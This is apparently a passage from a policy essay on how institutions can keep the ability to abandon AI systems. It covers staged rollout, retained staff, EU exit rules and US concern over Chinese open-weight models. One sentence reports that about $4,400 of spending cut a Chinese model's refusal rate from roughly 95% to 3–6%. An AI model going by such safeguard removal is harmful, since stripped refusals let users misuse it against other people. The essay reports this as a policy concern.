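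Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge also advised institutions to keep several technical options open and to prefer systems that still work tolerably well after someone makes a mistake. If institutions cannot tell what a remedy would cost, they should choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they abandon an option. They should also prefer many small units to a few large ones, though this gives up some economies of scale. The benefits agency could have followed this advice by dividing its work among regional offices, each free to adopt or drop the AI system.

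Collingridge also warned of a "hedging circle", using energy as his example. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, which makes the forecast look right. Similarly, Parliament got used to the benefits agency's quick decisions and set a deadline that only the AI system could meet.

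Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy asks how much of it is worth paying for. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people lacked the foresight and the instruments. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and an urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach. Croy thinks people can usually predict something. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars. Croy therefore recommends that some, but not necessarily all, of the technologies under development be easy to correct.

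Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This is at least half right for AI. The benefits agency can look at its staff, contracts and links to other systems and estimate what withdrawal would cost, even if it has no idea what harm might appear. But it can't decide how much to spend on making withdrawal cheaper without guessing how likely and how serious that harm is.

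### Measures that make leaving easier

The table lists eight measures that apply this advice to AI.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Fewer people rely on the system before its harms are known | Benefits arrive later | Slow, rare or secret harms do not appear in the early stages |
| Monitoring after deployment | People learn of harm sooner | Staff, logs and follow-up | Nobody measures the harm that occurs |
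| Several suppliers | Changing supplier is quicker | Connecting and testing each one | The suppliers fail together |
| Open-weight models | The developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy | Computers and specialists | The copy becomes outdated |
| Portable data and prompts | Changing supplier is cheaper | Doing without features that only one supplier offers | Prompts written for one model work badly on another |
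| Retained staff | Skills last longer | Wages | Staff only approve recommendations and lose practice |
| Rehearsed fallback | A sudden stop does less damage | Slower work during drills | Drills are too short or too easy |
| Expiry dates | Somebody has to decide whether to continue | Repeated reviews | Renewal becomes automatic |

A staged rollout is most useful if the agency decides beforehand what result would stop it. Otherwise each stage adds links, contracts and expectations, which make stopping harder as the evidence comes in.

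How well monitoring works depends on who does it. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did with lead. An AI supplier is in a similar position if no one else tests its model. Collingridge wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology became entrenched, but did not explain how the people affected could have a say in it.

Having several suppliers protects an institution only from failures that the suppliers do not share. A supplier whose system is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared data centre, both are down for about 44 hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that reliance on shared models or infrastructure can link failures. Having several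 suppliers also does not reduce reliance on AI itself, as the Pentagon's move to several models illustrates.

Prompts are easy to move to another model but may not work as well there. The agency can prepare by keeping perhaps 2,000 old claims on which experienced assessors have agreed, then running them through a rival supplier's model to see how many decisions change. This test costs little, and the agency can reuse the claims to check each update from its current supplier.

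Retained staff need real work to stay in practice. Suppose the agency keeps 40 of its 900 assessors in one office, where they decide the claims of about 18,000 randomly chosen households without AI. Their decisions would also give the agency a comparison group. If a tenth of those households write in their second language, the assessors will see about 1,800 such claims. If they refuse 10% of these and the AI system refuses 15% of similar claims elsewhere, the office will refuse about 90 fewer than it would at the system's rate, a gap far too large to be chance. But Parliament would have to exempt the office from the one-week deadline, and its claimants would wait longer for their rent money without having chosen to.

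Experience in aviation and medicine shows that fallbacks need practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, found that pilots' errors when flying by hand had increased, and urged airlines to let them practise during ordinary flights. Even a fallback that keeps an institution open can be much worse than normal service. When the WannaCry attack locked many computers in English hospitals in May 2017, staff turned to pen and paper, but the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Auditors found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, so at first it was unclear who was in charge.

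An expiry date ends permission to use a system unless somebody renews it. This helps if the institution can stop using the system on that date. The Post Office could not stop using Horizon, so it kept extending the contract. If the benefits agency's system had had an expiry date, the agency would probably have kept extending it too after the manual office closed.

### EU rules on leaving a supplier

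The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to have an exit strategy for outside digital services that support critical or important functions (*Article 28.8*, reproduced by myctrl.tools). The strategy must allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template* (2026) includes sections for alternative suppliers, moving data and recording tests.

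DORA has no separate category for AI models. A model that a supplier runs for a bank probably counts as an ICT service, because the definition in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* covers digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis, but a model that the bank downloads and runs itself probably does not. The function the model supports must also be important enough that a disruption would seriously affect the bank's finances or services. A model that helps decide loans might qualify, while one that drafts the staff newsletter would not.

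A bank can meet DORA's requirement by planning to move to another AI supplier, so DORA reduces dependence on vendors but doesn't require anyone to be able to work without AI. Even switching suppliers may be harder than planned. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports a warning from the vendor Copla that a bank may be legally free to end a service but unable to move it in practice.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers. A supplier can ask for at most two months' notice, normally has 30 days to complete the move, and may not charge for the move from January 2027. Customers can take their own data, which would probably include their prompts and the model's answers, but not the model itself. Lawmakers wrote these rules for cloud computing, and they probably cover hosted AI models too, though this is less certain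 than for ordinary cloud storage.

These rights may weaken. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would amend the Data Act and several other laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the changes were not yet law. Talks with the European Parliament could begin only after Parliament had agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

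Austria's government wants to go further and aim the switching duties at suppliers of basic computing infrastructure, according to OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). It wants lighter duties or exemptions for software and platforms, especially for custom-built systems and existing contracts. Most companies buy AI as software or through a platform, so they could lose some of the protection they probably have now.

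### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it. The developer then loses control of the copies, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An institution with its own copy need not worry that the developer will withdraw it, change it or read the institution's prompts.

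That also removes a possible protection, because there would be no supplier to object if a ministry used the model to search for opposition donors. Safeguards built into the model might not stop the ministry either. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that spending about $4,400 cut one Chinese model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

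Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them widely. Airbnb's assistant, which uses a Chinese model, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published a critical report on this trend. In its foreword, they compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

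*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword supports those figures with examples of hardware, but the chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

DoorDash, the food delivery company, gave the committees a similar estimate. It had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defined as spending at least 5,000 dollars on running them. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The company had a reason to make leaving sound easy. Still, six months is close to the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude, and removing software doesn't require physical work on masts.

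The chairs argue more persuasively that Chinese models are hard to detect in products. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that others buy. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. A customer that wants to stop using Chinese AI must first know that its products contain it. The chairs therefore propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would help customers identify models from any country.

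Users of open weights can also come to depend on future releases. A downloaded copy keeps working, but its users will want newer versions, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving away the models and selling the products around them.

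Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the chairs "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks. The chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system, and that DoorDash already treats the models' output as untrustworthy. Uren worries more that American developers cannot compete on price, since their models can cost up to 30 times as much, and supports the chairs' proposal for an American open-weight programme.

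Other criticism predates the report. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an outright ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said the administration may worry about harming start-ups. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The outlet has an obvious interest, but their point about costs fits the prices Uren reports.

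A ban could also increase dependence on American suppliers. In a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee quotes, the chairs acknowledged that open-weight models offer an alternative to a small number of proprietary suppliers. But the best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in the list they consulted. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its owner, SpaceX, develops its own AI models, but most companies would have to buy a replacement from another supplier.

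### What a fallback is worth

A small fallback preserves most of the gains of adopting AI, which answers the obvious objection that keeping one wastes them. If an assessor costs 50,000 a year, keeping the office of 40 would cost the benefits agency 2 million a year. Keeping all 900 assessors would cost 45 million, and the agency might as well not have bought the system.

Suppose the small office, its training course and a law that lets the agency return to the eight-week deadline in an emergency together cut the cost of leaving in the fifth year from 100 million to 60 million. The table shows what this saves if a harm comes to light that year and would otherwise continue indefinitely. Amounts are in millions, and the discount rate is 5%.

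| Yearly harm | Loss without the fallback | Loss with it | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40 (stay) | 40 (stay) | 0 |
| 4 | 80 (stay) | 60 (leave) | 20 |
| 10 | 100 (leave) | 60 (leave) | 40 |

Running the small office for five years costs 10 million. Without discounting, the office pays for itself if the chance of the middle case is above 50% or the chance of the worst case is above 25%. Those are high probabilities, so Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy is serious. The agency would be wasting its money on the office if the system could do only minor harm.

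The calculation leaves out some benefits. If the supplier's service stopped tomorrow, 40 assessors could at least decide the claims of families facing eviction. If no rival could replace the supplier, the agency would have reason to refuse any demand that cost it more than 60 million, rather than only those that cost more than 100 million. Comparing the assessors with the AI system might also reveal a harm years earlier, when leaving is cheaper.

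The agency may still decline to pay for the fallback. If it counts only a quarter of the harm to claimants, it would stay in all three cases, with or without the fallback, so the office would look like a waste of money. Private companies have another reason to cut spending, since a rival without a fallback can charge less. Mark Montgomery, a security expert who welcomed the chairs' report, told Smalley that companies ignore safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

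A law requiring every competitor to have a fallback would remove that disadvantage. It would have to require more than a written plan, which an institution can produce without keeping a single assessor. An inspector could arrive unannounced, choose 500 claims and ask the agency to decide them without AI.
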